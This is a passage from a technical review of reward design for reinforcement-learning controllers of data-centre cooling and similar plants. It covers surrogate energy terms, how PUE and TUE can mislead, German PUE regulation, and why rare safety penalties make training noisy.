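Engineers wrote all the rewards above by hand. In *DCoPilot*, a language model writes the reward, because operators keep adding servers and changing temperature limits, and each change could otherwise require a new agent. The operator describes the objective in ordinary language, and the model writes several candidate rewards as code. The system trains an agent on each candidate under the smallest and largest server loads and the strictest and loosest temperature limits. It then ranks the candidates by their results and gives the best ones back to the language model to improve.

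The published example includes a reward for temperatures close to a target, in addition to the power term and the clipping described earlier. The best reward formula is used to train agents for many combinations of load and temperature limit. A second neural network learns from those agents and can produce a policy for a new combination without further training.

The reward in that example has no PUE term, but PUE still influences which reward is chosen. The system ranks candidate rewards by temperature violations and by a score for the operator's objective, which for energy is reported as average PUE. An owner could do the same with handwritten rewards by training an agent on each one and comparing the agents' measured PUE and temperatures.

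In the first simulated room, *DCoPilot* achieved a PUE of 1.63 with an average temperature violation of 0.01 °C. A language model that chose the cooling settings directly achieved a better PUE of 1.60, but it overheated the room, with an average violation of 5.9 °C. A comparison based on PUE alone would have favoured the language model.

*DCoPilot* also did better than a conventional feedback controller written by a language model, which had a PUE of 1.75 in the first room. In a second room the difference was only 0.01, and when the task included humidity limits both had a PUE of 1.69. *DCoPilot*'s advantage in these tasks was mostly better compliance, because it kept temperature and humidity much closer to their limits.

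Without the results from the extreme conditions, the language model wrote different rewards, PUE in the first room was 1.73 instead of 1.63, and the average violation rose to 1.42 °C. The plant and the broad objective were the same, which suggests that the reward formula can matter considerably. However, the rewards also affected how well the second network could learn, so the formula may not account for the whole difference.

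### Reward and metric side by side

The table below summarises the agents' rewards and whether PUE was part of training, the results or both.

| Agent | Reward | Reported result | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | PUE, with penalties for hot air leaving the servers | PUE from 1.376 to 1.333, simulated | Trained on and reported |
| Moriyama and colleagues | Closeness to 23.5 °C, and total power | Total power down 22%, simulated | Neither |
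| Meta | Energy or water efficiency, without a formula | Fan energy down 20% and water down 4%, live | Neither |
| Zhan and colleagues | Cubed fan speed, valve opening and two temperature penalties | Air-side cooling energy down 14–21% relative to server energy, live | Neither |
| Zhang and colleagues | Total cooling energy, with temperature and humidity penalties | Energy down 3.08% or 4.09%, digital twin | Neither |
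| *LC-Opt* | Server temperature for one group of agents, cooling-tower power for the other | Tower power down 13%, time in temperature range up from 77% to 96%, simulated | Neither |
| *DCoPilot* | Machine-written, combining power and closeness to a target temperature | PUE of 1.63 to 1.69 in the three indoor energy tasks, simulated | Reported |

There is little direct evidence on how gains in reward compare with gains in PUE. The main results of these studies report PUE with temperature, or reward with power, but not reward with PUE.

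Li and colleagues report enough data to estimate the missing comparison for their agent. Based on their peak temperatures, the two penalties together added at most about 0.011 to the objective under the built-in controller and 0.014 under the agent. The objective therefore fell by between 0.03 and 0.05, while PUE fell by 0.043. The two changes were almost the same because PUE made up about 99% of the objective. This weighting also left little protection against overheating.

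In Zhan and colleagues' tests, by contrast, a large change in the reward formula made little difference to energy use. On a test rig with 22 servers, they multiplied the cold-aisle penalty by ten and trained a new agent. Cooling energy as a share of server energy rose from 29.7% to 31.0% at low load and fell from 26.9% to 26.1% at high load. Both agents kept the aisle below its temperature limit. Each test lasted only six hours, so differences this small may be due to chance.

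*LC-Opt* comes closest to a full comparison, although it uses cooling-tower power instead of PUE. It simulates liquid cooling modelled on Frontier's and uses separate agents for the servers and the towers, so no reward has to weigh temperature against energy. The agents that cool the servers receive the negative of the servers' temperatures as their reward, and those that run the towers receive the negative of the towers' power. The baseline follows Guideline 36, an industry standard for control sequences.

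With the best design, the average tower reward rose by 10% and tower power fell by 13%. The server-cooling reward rose by only 1.7%, but servers spent 96% of the time within their range of 20 to 40 °C, up from 77%. These percentages are hard to compare because the published rewards are positive even though the formulas are negative, which suggests that the software adds a constant or rescales them.

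*LC-Opt* tests seven control designs with each of two learning algorithms. With both algorithms, designs with a higher tower reward always had lower tower power. One would expect this when the reward contains only the quantity the owner measures.

The savings also depended on the size of the plant. When the researchers tested the best design on larger simulated plants without retraining it, it used 20% less tower power than the baseline with 25 cabinets but 2% more with 15. It kept the servers in range more often than the baseline at both sizes. The absolute power figures may not apply to the real machine. The baseline uses 237 kW of tower power for five cabinets, whereas Jadhav and Liu's figures imply roughly 150 to 170 kW for the whole of Frontier.

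Separate rewards can also hide a conflict between the agents' goals. In one test, an agent trained with soft actor-critic, another learning algorithm, controlled only the towers, while the standard rules still controlled server cooling. Its reward rose by 9% and tower power fell by 12%, so the training curve and energy figures would both have looked good. But the share of time the servers spent within their temperature range fell from 77% to 45%.

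## Reward terms, and PUE itself, that measure the wrong quantity

Many rewards contain an energy term that does not measure energy. The reward for Zhan and colleagues' cooling agent, for example, penalised the cube of its fan speeds and how far it opened its water valves. Such a surrogate is convenient when a plant lacks a power meter on each machine. But the agent learns to reduce the surrogate, so the energy it saves depends on how closely the surrogate tracks energy use.

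The exact formula for a fan penalty matters because fan power grows with the cube of speed. Two fans at half speed together use a quarter of the power of one fan at full speed, but their speeds add up to the same total. A penalty on total fan speed would therefore give an agent no incentive to choose the two slower fans.

### Command size as a surrogate for power

Wang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested a surrogate on three simulated underwater vehicles. Thrusters use most of such a vehicle's fixed energy supply, so lower thruster power means a longer mission. The BlueROV has six thrusters, the BlueROV-Heavy has eight, and the hybrid aerial–underwater vehicle (HAUV) has propellers that tilt independently. Each vehicle had to hold a position and follow a figure of eight, a circle and a spiral, for a total of twelve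 settings.

In each setting, Wang and colleagues trained three agents with PPO. The agents had the same network, observations, task reward and amount of training, and differed only in how their objective treated energy:

- The task-only agent earned reward for staying close to its target and had no energy term.
- The bonus agent also received w·exp(−‖a‖) at every step. Here a is the list of thruster commands, ‖a‖ is its overall size and w is a fixed weight.
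- The budget agent had a limit on average thruster power, in watts. Training raised the weight on power while the agent was over the limit and lowered it while the agent was under.

The table gives average thruster power, with the share of successful episodes in brackets.

| Task | Vehicle | Task-only agent | Bonus agent | Budget agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | BlueROV | 2,196 W (80%) | 1,935 W (72%) | 1,636 W (79%) |
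| Hold position | BlueROV-Heavy | 1,612 W (100%) | 1,544 W (99%) | 1,103 W (100%) |
| Hold position | HAUV | 1,908 W (71%) | 2,029 W (18%) | 751 W (56%) |
| Figure of eight | BlueROV | 2,054 W (71%) | 2,027 W (72%) | 1,664 W (92%) |
| Figure of eight | BlueROV-Heavy | 1,893 W (100%) | 2,165 W (100%) | 1,448 W (100%) |
| Figure of eight | HAUV | 2,049 W (96%) | 2,061 W (98%) | 1,041 W (99%) |
| Circle | BlueROV | 2,255 W (35%) | 2,121 W (48%) | 1,746 W (45%) |
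| Circle | BlueROV-Heavy | 2,118 W (98%) | 2,316 W (97%) | 1,720 W (95%) |
| Circle | HAUV | 2,341 W (96%) | 2,265 W (98%) | 1,092 W (98%) |
| Spiral | BlueROV | 2,141 W (52%) | 2,212 W (47%) | 1,558 W (59%) |
| Spiral | BlueROV-Heavy | 1,912 W (99%) | 2,243 W (100%) | 1,645 W (100%) |
| Spiral | HAUV | 2,378 W (99%) | 2,105 W (97%) | 834 W (100%) |

The bonus agent drew more power than the task-only agent in six of the twelve settings. Averaged over all twelve, the two drew almost the same power, at 2,085 W and 2,071 W. The budget agent drew the least power in every setting, 14–65% less than the task-only agent.

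Some of the six increases are too small to mean much. The HAUV's extra 12 W on the figure of eight is well within the variation between test episodes, and Wang and colleagues do not report how much results varied between repeated training runs. The evidence is clearer for the BlueROV-Heavy, because the bonus raised its power by 9–17% on all three paths. The HAUV did worst when holding position, where its power rose by 6% and its success rate fell from 71% to 18%.

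### How smaller commands can use more power

In the simulator, a thruster's power grows roughly with thrust to the power of 1.6, and reverse thrust takes more power than forward thrust. The bonus, however, depends only on the size of the commands. A vehicle with eight thrusters illustrates how much the bonus and the power used can differ, assuming that thrust is proportional to the command and that ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared commands.

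One thruster at full command gives ‖a‖ = 1, and so do eight thrusters at 35%. The bonus is the same, but the eight thrusters draw 52% more power. Reversing a thruster at the same command also leaves the bonus unchanged but increases the power draw.

The exponential also makes the bonus a poor measure of power saved. Cutting all eight commands from 100% to 50% raises the bonus by about 0.18w, and cutting them from 20% to 10% raises it by about 0.19w, although the first cut saves 13 times as much power. The bonus therefore gives an agent little reason to avoid the strongest commands, which waste the most energy. A vehicle that alternates between full thrust and none uses 52% more power than one at steady half thrust, but receives a higher average bonus (0.53w compared with 0.24w).

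On–off switching probably does not explain the BlueROV-Heavy's results, because the bonus agent's commands changed less from step to step than the task-only agent's on all three paths. Spreading effort over more thrusters or using more reverse thrust could explain the results, but Wang and colleagues do not report how large the commands were or how the agents distributed them among the thrusters.

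### A wrong measure or a wrong weight

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the bonus agent's poor results: command size is the wrong measure, and a single fixed weight cannot suit every vehicle and task. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the budget agent both uses power in watts instead of command size and has a weight that adjusts during training.

Two more agents would be needed to separate the effect of adapting the weight from the effect of applying it to watts instead of command size: one with a fixed weight on watts, and one with an adjustable weight that holds command size to a limit. Without those agents, Wang and colleagues' data are not enough to support their conclusion that the benefit comes from adapting the weight.

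Some algebra suggests that a wrong weight alone would not raise power. Let J be the task reward and P the average power, and suppose that training finds the best policy for each objective. Policy 0 maximises J, and policy w maximises J − w·P, so

J₀ ≥ J_w  and  J_w − w·P_w ≥ J₀ − w·P₀

Rearranging gives

w·(P₀ − P_w) ≥ J₀ − J_w ≥ 0

so P_w cannot exceed P₀. A penalty on actual watts may save too little or ruin the task if its weight is wrong, but it cannot increase power. An increase has to come from the wrong measure or from training that did not find the best policy.

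Training fell short for the BlueROV. On the circle, its task-only agent earned a task reward of 242, while the bonus and budget agents earned 310 and 305 even though they also had to account for energy. On the BlueROV-Heavy, the task-only agent had the highest task reward in all four tasks, as expected. The extra power there is therefore more likely to come from measuring the wrong quantity, though training an agent with a fixed weight on watts would be a better test.

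The power budget had a drawback too. When holding position, the HAUV's budget agent used 61% less power than the task-only agent, but it succeeded in 56% of episodes, compared with 71% for the task-only agent. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the tight budget, which left too little power for strong corrections. An operator who cared more about position could set a higher budget.

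All of these results come from simulation, where power is calculated from a curve fitted to the thruster's datasheet. On a real vehicle, the curve would be a proxy too if worn or fouled propellers drew more power than the datasheet predicts.

### Rewarding PUE itself

The obvious remedy for a data centre is to reward the intended metric directly, as Li and colleagues did with PUE. This avoids a mismatch between the reward and PUE, but PUE can also improve while the site uses more electricity. It is a ratio, and a cooling agent can influence both parts of it:

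PUE = 1 + overhead / computing

Overhead is the energy used by cooling and everything else outside the computing equipment. Server fans count as computing equipment, so an agent that makes them work harder increases the denominator of PUE.

Suppose the agent at the example facility can supply air at three temperatures, with these effects on power:

| Supply air | Cooling | Computing, including server fans | Other | Site total | PUE |
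|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 °C | 350 kW | 1,000 kW | 80 kW | 1,430 kW | 1.43 |
| 25 °C | 315 kW | 1,010 kW | 80 kW | 1,405 kW | 1.39 |
| 28 °C | 300 kW | 1,070 kW | 80 kW | 1,450 kW | 1.36 |

An agent rewarded for low PUE would choose 28 °C, where the site uses 20 kW more than it did at the start and 45 kW more than at 25 °C, the temperature an agent rewarded for low total power would choose. A chart of PUE would show an improvement for both agents.

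These numbers are invented, but an extra 70 kW for fans is plausible. According to SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, fans use 5% to 15% of a server's power, which would be 50 to 150 kW at this site. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so the fans would need to spin only about a third faster to go from 50 to 120 kW. SIGARCH also warns that heavier fan use can make PUE misleadingly low.

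Like fans, a server's transistors use more power in warm air. They leak current even when idle, and this leakage grows exponentially with temperature. Arroba, Risco-Martín and colleagues (2023), in *Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Dynamic Management of Computing and Cooling Energy*, put static power, which includes leakage, at about 30–50% of the total in modern electronics. They object that operators choose cooling setpoints without considering it.

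Arroba and colleagues instead chose the cooling temperature, the placement of work on servers and the processor speeds together. In simulations based on real workload records, this saved up to 21.74% of the energy used for computing and cooling combined. The saving comes from all three decisions, so it does not show how much energy an agent would save by improving the cooling temperature alone.

Fan control, like air temperature, can move work across the boundary between cooling and computing. *TUE, a new energy-efficiency metric applied at ORNL's Jaguar* (Patterson, Poole and colleagues, 2013) compares three hypothetical data centres with the same servers and workload. One moves air with both building fans and server fans, another with server fans alone and the third with building fans alone. The site with only server fans has the lowest PUE and the site with only building fans the highest,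 regardless of which uses the least energy. A learning agent could cause a smaller version of this shift by slowing the building fans until the server fans sped up to compensate.

The same effect could have made the result of Zhan and colleagues' live trial look better than it was, because the trial measured the cooling units' energy relative to the servers'. The cold aisles did not get warmer under their agent, but it ran the cooling units' fans more slowly, which might have made the servers' own fans work harder. Measuring server-fan power separately would show whether that happened.

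### Energy savings that make PUE worse

PUE can also rise when a site saves electricity. If the example facility cuts its computing load by 100 kW and its cooling by 25 kW, it uses 125 kW less in total, but its PUE rises from 1.43 to 1.45 (1,305 / 900).

The general rule follows from the ratio. With ΔO for the change in overhead and ΔC for the change in computing power, PUE at this facility falls when

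ΔO < 0.43 · ΔC

while total power falls when

ΔO + ΔC < 0

The factor of 0.43 is the overhead per kilowatt of computing before the change. If computing power drops by 100 kW, overhead has to drop by more than 43 kW for PUE to improve. If server fans draw an extra 70 kW, PUE improves even if overhead rises by as much as 30 kW.

Learning agents already produce savings of this kind. *K8S Power Irrigation* (Bellal, Lahlou and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to adjust processor frequencies on a cloud-computing testbed. One agent quickly restores performance when a service responds too slowly, and another lowers power once performance is acceptable. Together they cut server power by 23–30% compared with running the processors at maximum frequency, and response times exceeded their limits less than 2–3% of the time.

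Suppose similar agents cut computing power at the example facility by 25%, to 750 kW, and cooling power falls by the same proportion. The site then uses 24% less electricity, but PUE rises to 1.46 because the other 80 kW of overhead is fixed. If the owner installed a new cooling agent in the same month and judged it by PUE, the agent would appear to have made the plant less efficient.

Patterson and colleagues work through a similar case with 10,000 servers. Better power supplies, voltage regulators and fans reduce each server's draw from 330 W to 266 W, while the site's cooling and power systems use as much power as before. Site power falls from 5.3 to 4.66 MW, but PUE rises from 1.6 to 1.74.

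In their view, PUE is meant for tracking a building's infrastructure, so it correctly rose when the infrastructure did not scale down with the servers. That is a reasonable defence of PUE as a diagnostic for engineers. It is still a problem as a training reward, because an agent that controls both servers and cooling could lose reward for saving energy.

PUE also doesn't measure whether the servers are doing useful work. SIGARCH mentions a Microsoft report that graphics processors in the company's deep-learning deployments were busy less than half the time. The electricity an idle processor uses counts as computing energy, so switching off idle equipment can raise PUE, just as fitting better power supplies can.

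### ITUE, TUE and total power

Patterson and colleagues propose applying the idea of PUE inside the server. Their IT-power usage effectiveness (ITUE) is the energy entering the computing equipment divided by the energy that reaches its processors, memory, storage and network components. Multiplying ITUE by PUE gives total-power usage effectiveness (TUE), which is the site's total energy divided by the energy reaching those components. Server fans and power-supply losses count as overhead in TUE, so moving a fan from the building into a server no longer improves the score.

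In the case with 10,000 servers, the better equipment lowers TUE from 2.67 to 2.33, in line with the drop in site power. Patterson and colleagues also calculated TUE for Jaguar, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its building had a PUE of 1.25, which suggests that 80% of the electricity did useful work. The ITUE was 1.49 and the TUE 1.86, so only about 54% reached the computing components.

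That figure is partly an estimate. Jaguar had no meters beyond its cabinets' power supplies, and manufacturers often keep the efficiency of later conversion stages secret, so Patterson and colleagues used a value of 84% based on public information about other supercomputers.

TUE still leaves some of the problem in place. Suppose 750 kW of the example facility's 1,000 kW of computing power reaches the processors and other components, and fans and conversion losses take the rest. The two ratios then respond to changes as follows:

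| Change | Site total | PUE | TUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,430 kW | 1.43 | 1.91 |
| Warmer air: 50 kW less cooling, 70 kW more for server fans | 1,450 kW | 1.36 | 1.93 |
| Warmer air: 50 kW less cooling, 50 kW more for server fans, 20 kW more leakage | 1,450 kW | 1.36 | 1.88 |
| Better power supplies and fans: 100 kW less, with 25 kW less cooling | 1,305 kW | 1.45 | 1.74 |
| More efficient processors: 100 kW less, with 25 kW less cooling | 1,305 kW | 1.45 | 2.01 |

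TUE moves in the right direction when only fans and power supplies change. But leakage occurs inside the processors, so it counts as computing energy, and even a modest amount makes TUE improve while the site uses more power. More efficient processors make TUE worse, as Patterson and colleagues acknowledge. They also advise reporting the temperature with the ratios, because it can push PUE and ITUE in opposite directions.

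Perspectives' *PUE and Total Power Usage Efficiency (tPUE)*, which proposes a similarly named metric, begins by objecting more broadly that any single number for a complex system will leave out important details and be easy to game. The post still defends PUE as a rough guide to a building's power and cooling equipment.

Patterson and colleagues would ideally divide useful work by total energy, but data centres do so many kinds of work that there is no agreed definition of useful work. A cooling agent can avoid this problem because it does not choose the work. If the servers complete the same jobs on time, the controller with the lower total energy use is more efficient. Moriyama and colleagues' reward penalised total electrical power, so it already included any extra power for server fans.

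Total power is a noisy reward for training, because a busy hour might add 100 kW whatever the agent does, while a better setpoint saves 10 kW. A designer can reduce this noise by subtracting the power the site would be expected to draw for the same work in the same weather. As long as the agent cannot influence the estimate, the subtraction does not change which policy is best. The estimate should be based on the jobs the servers receive, because one based on measured server power would rise with the server fans and cancel the penalty for using them.

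### Water

None of these energy measures includes water. Evaporative cooling uses less electricity than mechanical chillers because evaporating water carries away much of the heat. If it cut the example facility's cooling power from 350 to 200 kW, PUE would fall to 1.28. At 1.4 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing, the site would use about 12 million litres a year, or roughly 9 litres for each kilowatt-hour of electricity saved.

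An agent that could choose between dry and evaporative cooling would use water whenever doing so lowered PUE, even during a drought. Water use is usually measured by water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres a site uses per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. Adding WUE to the reward would give the agent a reason to save water, but WUE has the same denominator as PUE, so extra server-fan power would improve both. Litres of water used, with a price or limit that reflects local supply, would be a safer reward term.

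### PUE limits in law

Governments have started to set legal limits on PUE. According to MyBusinessFuture's *EnEfG and AI Power*, Germany's Energy Efficiency Act requires new data centres above 300 kW to have a PUE of 1.2 or lower from July 2026, and existing ones to reach 1.5 later.

A limit on PUE can discourage sites from reducing their computing load. A site with 1,000 kW of computing load and 490 kW of overhead has a PUE of 1.49, which complies with a limit of 1.5. If it cuts computing by 100 kW and overhead by 35 kW, it uses 135 kW less power, but its PUE rises to 1.51, above the limit.

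Germany's cabinet approved an amendment on 24 June 2026 that would raise the PUE limits, extend deadlines and increase the size at which the law applies (Langer, 2026, *EnefG Amendment Eases Data Center Efficiency Rules*). The government calls the bill urgent because Germany has missed the deadline for implementing the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive (Bundesregierung, 2026, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie*). The bill was still before parliament in December (Bundestag, 2026, *EU- Energieeffizienzrichtlinie wird umgesetzt*).

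Part of the debate was about which PUE to regulate. An earlier draft would have judged new buildings by their design PUE, which is calculated from the plans, instead of PUE measured in operation. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) asked the government to reverse this change. Öko-Institut, in *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie*, also called for measurements in operation, because the planning data assume the data centre runs at an ideal load.

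The difference between design PUE and operating PUE can determine whether a site complies with a PUE limit. If the example facility runs at half its planned load and its cooling power also halves, it draws 500 kW for computing, 175 kW for cooling and the same 80 kW for everything else. Its PUE rises from the design value of 1.43 to 1.51.

The cabinet's bill still assesses PUE as an annual average, which Gleiss Lutz's *Data centre update* describes as a practical challenge for many operators. The industry association Bitkom (2026) considers PUE an important indicator but too narrow to be the only measure, and argues that utilisation matters as well. A utilisation requirement would give operators a reason to switch off idle servers, which PUE alone does not, but they could also meet it by keeping servers busy with unnecessary work.

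## Penalties that are rarely triggered

A penalty that measures exactly the right quantity can still be of little use in training if it is zero at almost every step, as many safety penalties are. Racks seldom overheat in a well-run data centre, so an agent may go through days of simulated operation without incurring an overheating penalty. When a violation does occur, the penalty is so large that it hides small differences in energy use.

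### How the agent judges its actions

PPO, which trained several of the agents described so far, is a policy-gradient method. Its policy gives each possible action a probability, and training adjusts those probabilities directly. One round of training has five steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a fixed number of time steps, often 2,048, and records every state, action and reward. It draws its actions at random according to their probabilities, so it tries different settings in similar conditions.
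2. For each action, the algorithm adds up the rewards that followed, discounting later ones.
3. It subtracts the return it expected from that state, which a second neural network, the critic, predicts. The difference is the action's advantage.
4. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.
5. It discards the recorded batch and starts again with the new policy.

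In symbols, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters in the direction

g = average over the batch of ∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, a)

where A is the estimated advantage and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. Some methods keep safety costs apart from the reward and train a separate critic to predict them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a positive cost advantage then means the action was more costly than expected, so the algorithm makes it less likely.

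This procedure does not identify what caused a violation. The algorithm relies on averages, so if warmer air leads to more overheating, actions that set warmer air will have lower average returns over a large enough number of steps.

### One violation in a thousand steps

Suppose a rack overheats at random, on average once every 1,000 steps, and each violation carries a penalty of 100. The average penalty is 0.1 per step, but the standard deviation for a single step is about 3.2. Over a batch of 2,048 steps, about a week at five minutes per step, the standard error of the average is 3.2/√2,048, or about 0.07. The chance that a batch contains no violations is 0.999^2,048, or about 13%.

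| Violations in the batch | Share of batches | Average penalty per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0 |
| 1 | 26% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.20 |
| 5 or more | 6% | 0.24 or more |

At the example facility, where the reward subtracts cooling power divided by 350 kW, a 3% energy saving adds 0.03 per step, which is less than half the standard error. Reducing the standard error to 0.015 would take about 44,000 steps, or five months of operation.

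The agent compares actions within a batch, which is no easier. Suppose a cooler and a warmer setting are equally safe and chosen equally often, and the warmer one saves 0.03 per step. In about 35% of batches, more violations will follow the warmer setting by chance, and it will appear worse despite the saving.

Real estimates are even noisier, because each violation also lowers the return of earlier actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 100 lowers the return of an action one hour earlier by 89, whether or not that action contributed to the overheating. Violations also tend to come in runs, since a hot rack takes time to cool. If they came in runs of ten, with the same average penalty, about 81% of batches would contain none and the standard error would triple to 0.22.

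Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe the same problem in self-driving cars, where crashes are far rarer than one in a thousand steps. They show that if ordinary driving contributes nothing to the expected gradient, estimating the gradient from all the data instead of only the rare events can multiply the variance by the inverse of the events' frequency. For an event that occurs once in 1,000 steps, the factor is 1,000.

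That figure depends on the assumption that ordinary steps are as noisy as the critical ones, which Liu and Feng consider most plausible early in training. The figure also applies poorly to a cooling reward, because ordinary steps contain nearly all the information about energy use, and an agent trained only on violations would learn nothing about saving power.

### Ignoring the risk, or overcooling

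If violations are rare enough, the agent may treat a risky setting as safe. Suppose the warmer setting saves 0.03 per step but raises the violation rate from 0.10% to 0.15%. The extra violations add 0.05 per step in penalties, so the setting is worse overall. But in about half of all batches, it produces no more violations than the cooler setting, so it looks better.

The errors would average out over a long enough run, because the large penalties in batches with violations count for more. PPO weakens this correction by limiting how far one batch can change the policy. Many implementations also divide the advantages by their standard deviation in each batch, which gives batches without violations too much influence. For example, if the cooling term varies by about 0.1 from step to step, a saving of 0.03 counts roughly 30 times as much in a batch without violations as in one with two.

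The agent can also overreact to violations. About 6% of batches contain five or more, which makes the average penalty in those batches more than twice its true value. The algorithm then lowers the probability of the settings that preceded the violations, including harmless ones, and the agent shifts towards colder air. Once it cools heavily, it causes no more violations, but it also stops trying warmer air and so gets little new evidence that a moderately warmer setting would have been safe. With a gain of only 0.03 per step, it returns to warmer settings slowly.

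*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports both outcomes in a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and lost reward for leaving a safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot ran up very large safety costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. Leaving the safe area was not rare for a robot running in that circle, so a badly chosen weight can cause either outcome even when the penalty isn't sparse.

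### Delayed violations and optimistic critics

Thermal inertia delays the violation that an action causes. If the agent slows the fans at 14:00 and a rack passes its limit at 14:40, eight steps lie between them. The agent may already have been speeding the fans up again in some of those steps, but these corrective actions receive the most blame because they are closest to the penalty.

PPO usually makes this worse by discounting unexpected outcomes a second time to reduce noise. With a common discount factor of 0.99 and a second factor of 0.95, an action receives 48% of the blame for an unexpected violation one hour later and 0.3% after eight hours. For slower effects, such as using up a tank of chilled water overnight, the agent depends on the critic to predict the violation in advance.

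Critics tend to underestimate danger. Suppose three settings all have a true future cost of 10, and the critic estimates 8, 10 and 12. The errors average zero, but an agent that picks the setting with the lowest estimate will underestimate its cost by 2. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared critics' estimates with the average cost over 1,000 actual episodes for two constrained learning methods, one of them Achiam and colleagues'. The estimates were consistently too low during training, so dangerous states looked safe and the agents kept visiting them for the reward.

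This bias can arise even when violations are common. Rarity adds another problem, because a critic cannot predict an event that never appears in its data. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a minimal example. A safe action has no reward and no cost, while an unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The agent learns from a model that predicts zero cost for both actions, because its data never included the unsafe event. The algorithm measures the real violations and keeps raising the weight on cost, but the weighted cost stays at zero because the predicted cost is zero, so the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action.

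A critic can also learn the whole distribution of future costs instead of the average. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) does this and then limits the average of the worst cases. In the example with one violation per 1,000 steps, the average penalty is 0.1, but the average over the worst 1% of steps is 10. This makes a rare cost much harder to overlook, if the data contain some violations.

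### Binary and graded penalties

A binary penalty is the same for any violation, however small. If a rack is at 32 °C and its limit is 27 °C, cooling it to 30 °C leaves the binary penalty unchanged, so the agent gets no signal that it is moving in the right direction. A penalty equal to the squared distance from the limit would fall from 25 to 9.

*Energy Optimization for HVAC Systems in Multi-VAV Open Offices* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the squared and binary penalties in a simulated office in South Carolina with six connected temperature zones. The agent decided which zones to hold between 71 and 74 °F (about 22 to 23 °C). With the squared penalty, it reached its best reward after five passes through a simulated year. With the binary penalty, it took 20 passes to reach the same level, and its reward was still fluctuating after 40.

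The comparison has some weaknesses. It uses reward curves even though the two rewards have different formulas. Energy use and time outside the band would have been fairer measures. The agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action and picks the highest, so the result does not directly measure noise in a policy gradient. Violations were also not especially rare, since the building's existing schedule left the temperature outside the band 3.7% of the time.

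Wang and colleagues judged comfort by the share of time outside the band. The binary penalty matched that metric exactly but trained worse than the squared penalty, which is only a proxy for it. Under the squared penalty, ten steps at 0.1 degrees outside the band add up to a penalty of only 0.1, while one step at 2 degrees outside gives a penalty of 4. An agent could therefore make many tiny violations for little penalty, even though each one counts fully towards the time outside the band.

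A graded penalty that starts at the limit is still zero in 999 steps out of 1,000, because grading it does not make violations more frequent. To give earlier feedback, the penalty has to start below the limit, as the smooth penalties in Zhan and colleagues' data centre reward do. The agent then has an incentive to cool racks that are already safe.

### A reward that arrives only at the end

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Constrained Beam Search for Parameter Optimization of Paper Drying*, used a reward that is zero until the last step of each run. Their PPO agent configured a simulated paper dryer with up to 12 modules in a row, choosing one of four module types and one of 11 air temperatures for each. The final reward was the energy saved relative to a conventional optimiser's solution, in kilojoules per square metre of paper, minus a penalty of 1,000 if the paper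 was still wet after the twelfth module.

Good solutions saved about 16 kJ/m², so the penalty for one wet sheet cancelled the savings from roughly 60 good runs. After 5 million of the 10 million training steps, the average reward levelled off below zero. When the agent always took its most probable action, it failed at five of the 11 machine speeds tested because the simulated paper boiled or dried out too far. At the other six, it used 13.1 kJ/m² (about 1.5%) more energy than the baseline.

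The agent had still learned something useful, because a search that used the same policy to explore up to 256 sequences of modules at once found solutions that saved 15.9 kJ/m² on average. The sparse reward may explain why the policy alone was not accurate enough, but Chen and colleagues did not train an agent on a denser reward for comparison. The conventional optimiser could also set the air temperature exactly, while the agent had only 11 levels to choose from.

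Sparse costs also cause problems for specialised safety methods. The method in *SB-TRPO* (2025) should in theory improve both reward and safety at every small step. Training sometimes departed from this, which the paper attributes partly to sparse costs, because the agent in its navigation tasks incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) similarly acknowledge in *CSPO* that their method needs accurate estimates of how the policy affects cost, and that these estimates may become noisy when costs are sparse.

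### Giving the agent earlier warnings

Making rare events common in simulation can provide more information. *FIRE* (2022), which studies moving computing tasks between servers that occasionally fail, simulates failures more often than they occur and gives each one less weight to compensate. If a failure happens once in 1,000 steps in practice but once in ten in the simulator, each simulated failure counts for a hundredth as much. The average penalty is still 0.1 per step, but its standard error over 2,048 steps falls from 0.07 to less than 0.01.

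This method works for events that the designer can switch on, such as a broken pump or a sudden rise in server load. It is harder to apply to overheating that builds up gradually from the agent's own choices. Liu and Feng warn that the variance of such methods can grow exponentially with the number of variables. They recommend training on near misses as well as crashes, because the agent needs examples of avoiding the penalty. In a cooling plant, a near miss would be a hot afternoon when the racks almost reached their temperature limit.

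Another approach is to penalise the agent for risk before anything goes wrong. Achiam and colleagues gave their robots a penalty of 1 for being in an unsafe state. They added a learned model's estimate of the probability of entering such a state within a fixed time, which they note smooths out sparse constraints. Agents trained with the added penalty generally kept closer to the true safety limit, but the benefit was modest because those trained without it also nearly met the limit.

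The added cost may have helped only because it made the requirement stricter. Because the added cost is never negative, an agent that keeps the combined cost within the limit has to keep the original cost even lower. A comparison with an agent trained on the original cost alone, with a tighter limit, would have separated the effect of the stricter requirement from any other effect of the added cost.

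Gao and colleagues store recent unsafe states in a memory and add a penalty whenever the agent nears one of them. They report far fewer violations in training, with rewards similar to those of other methods. Their algorithm also reduces the penalty when the critic starts to overestimate danger, which limits excessive caution.

### Potential-based shaping

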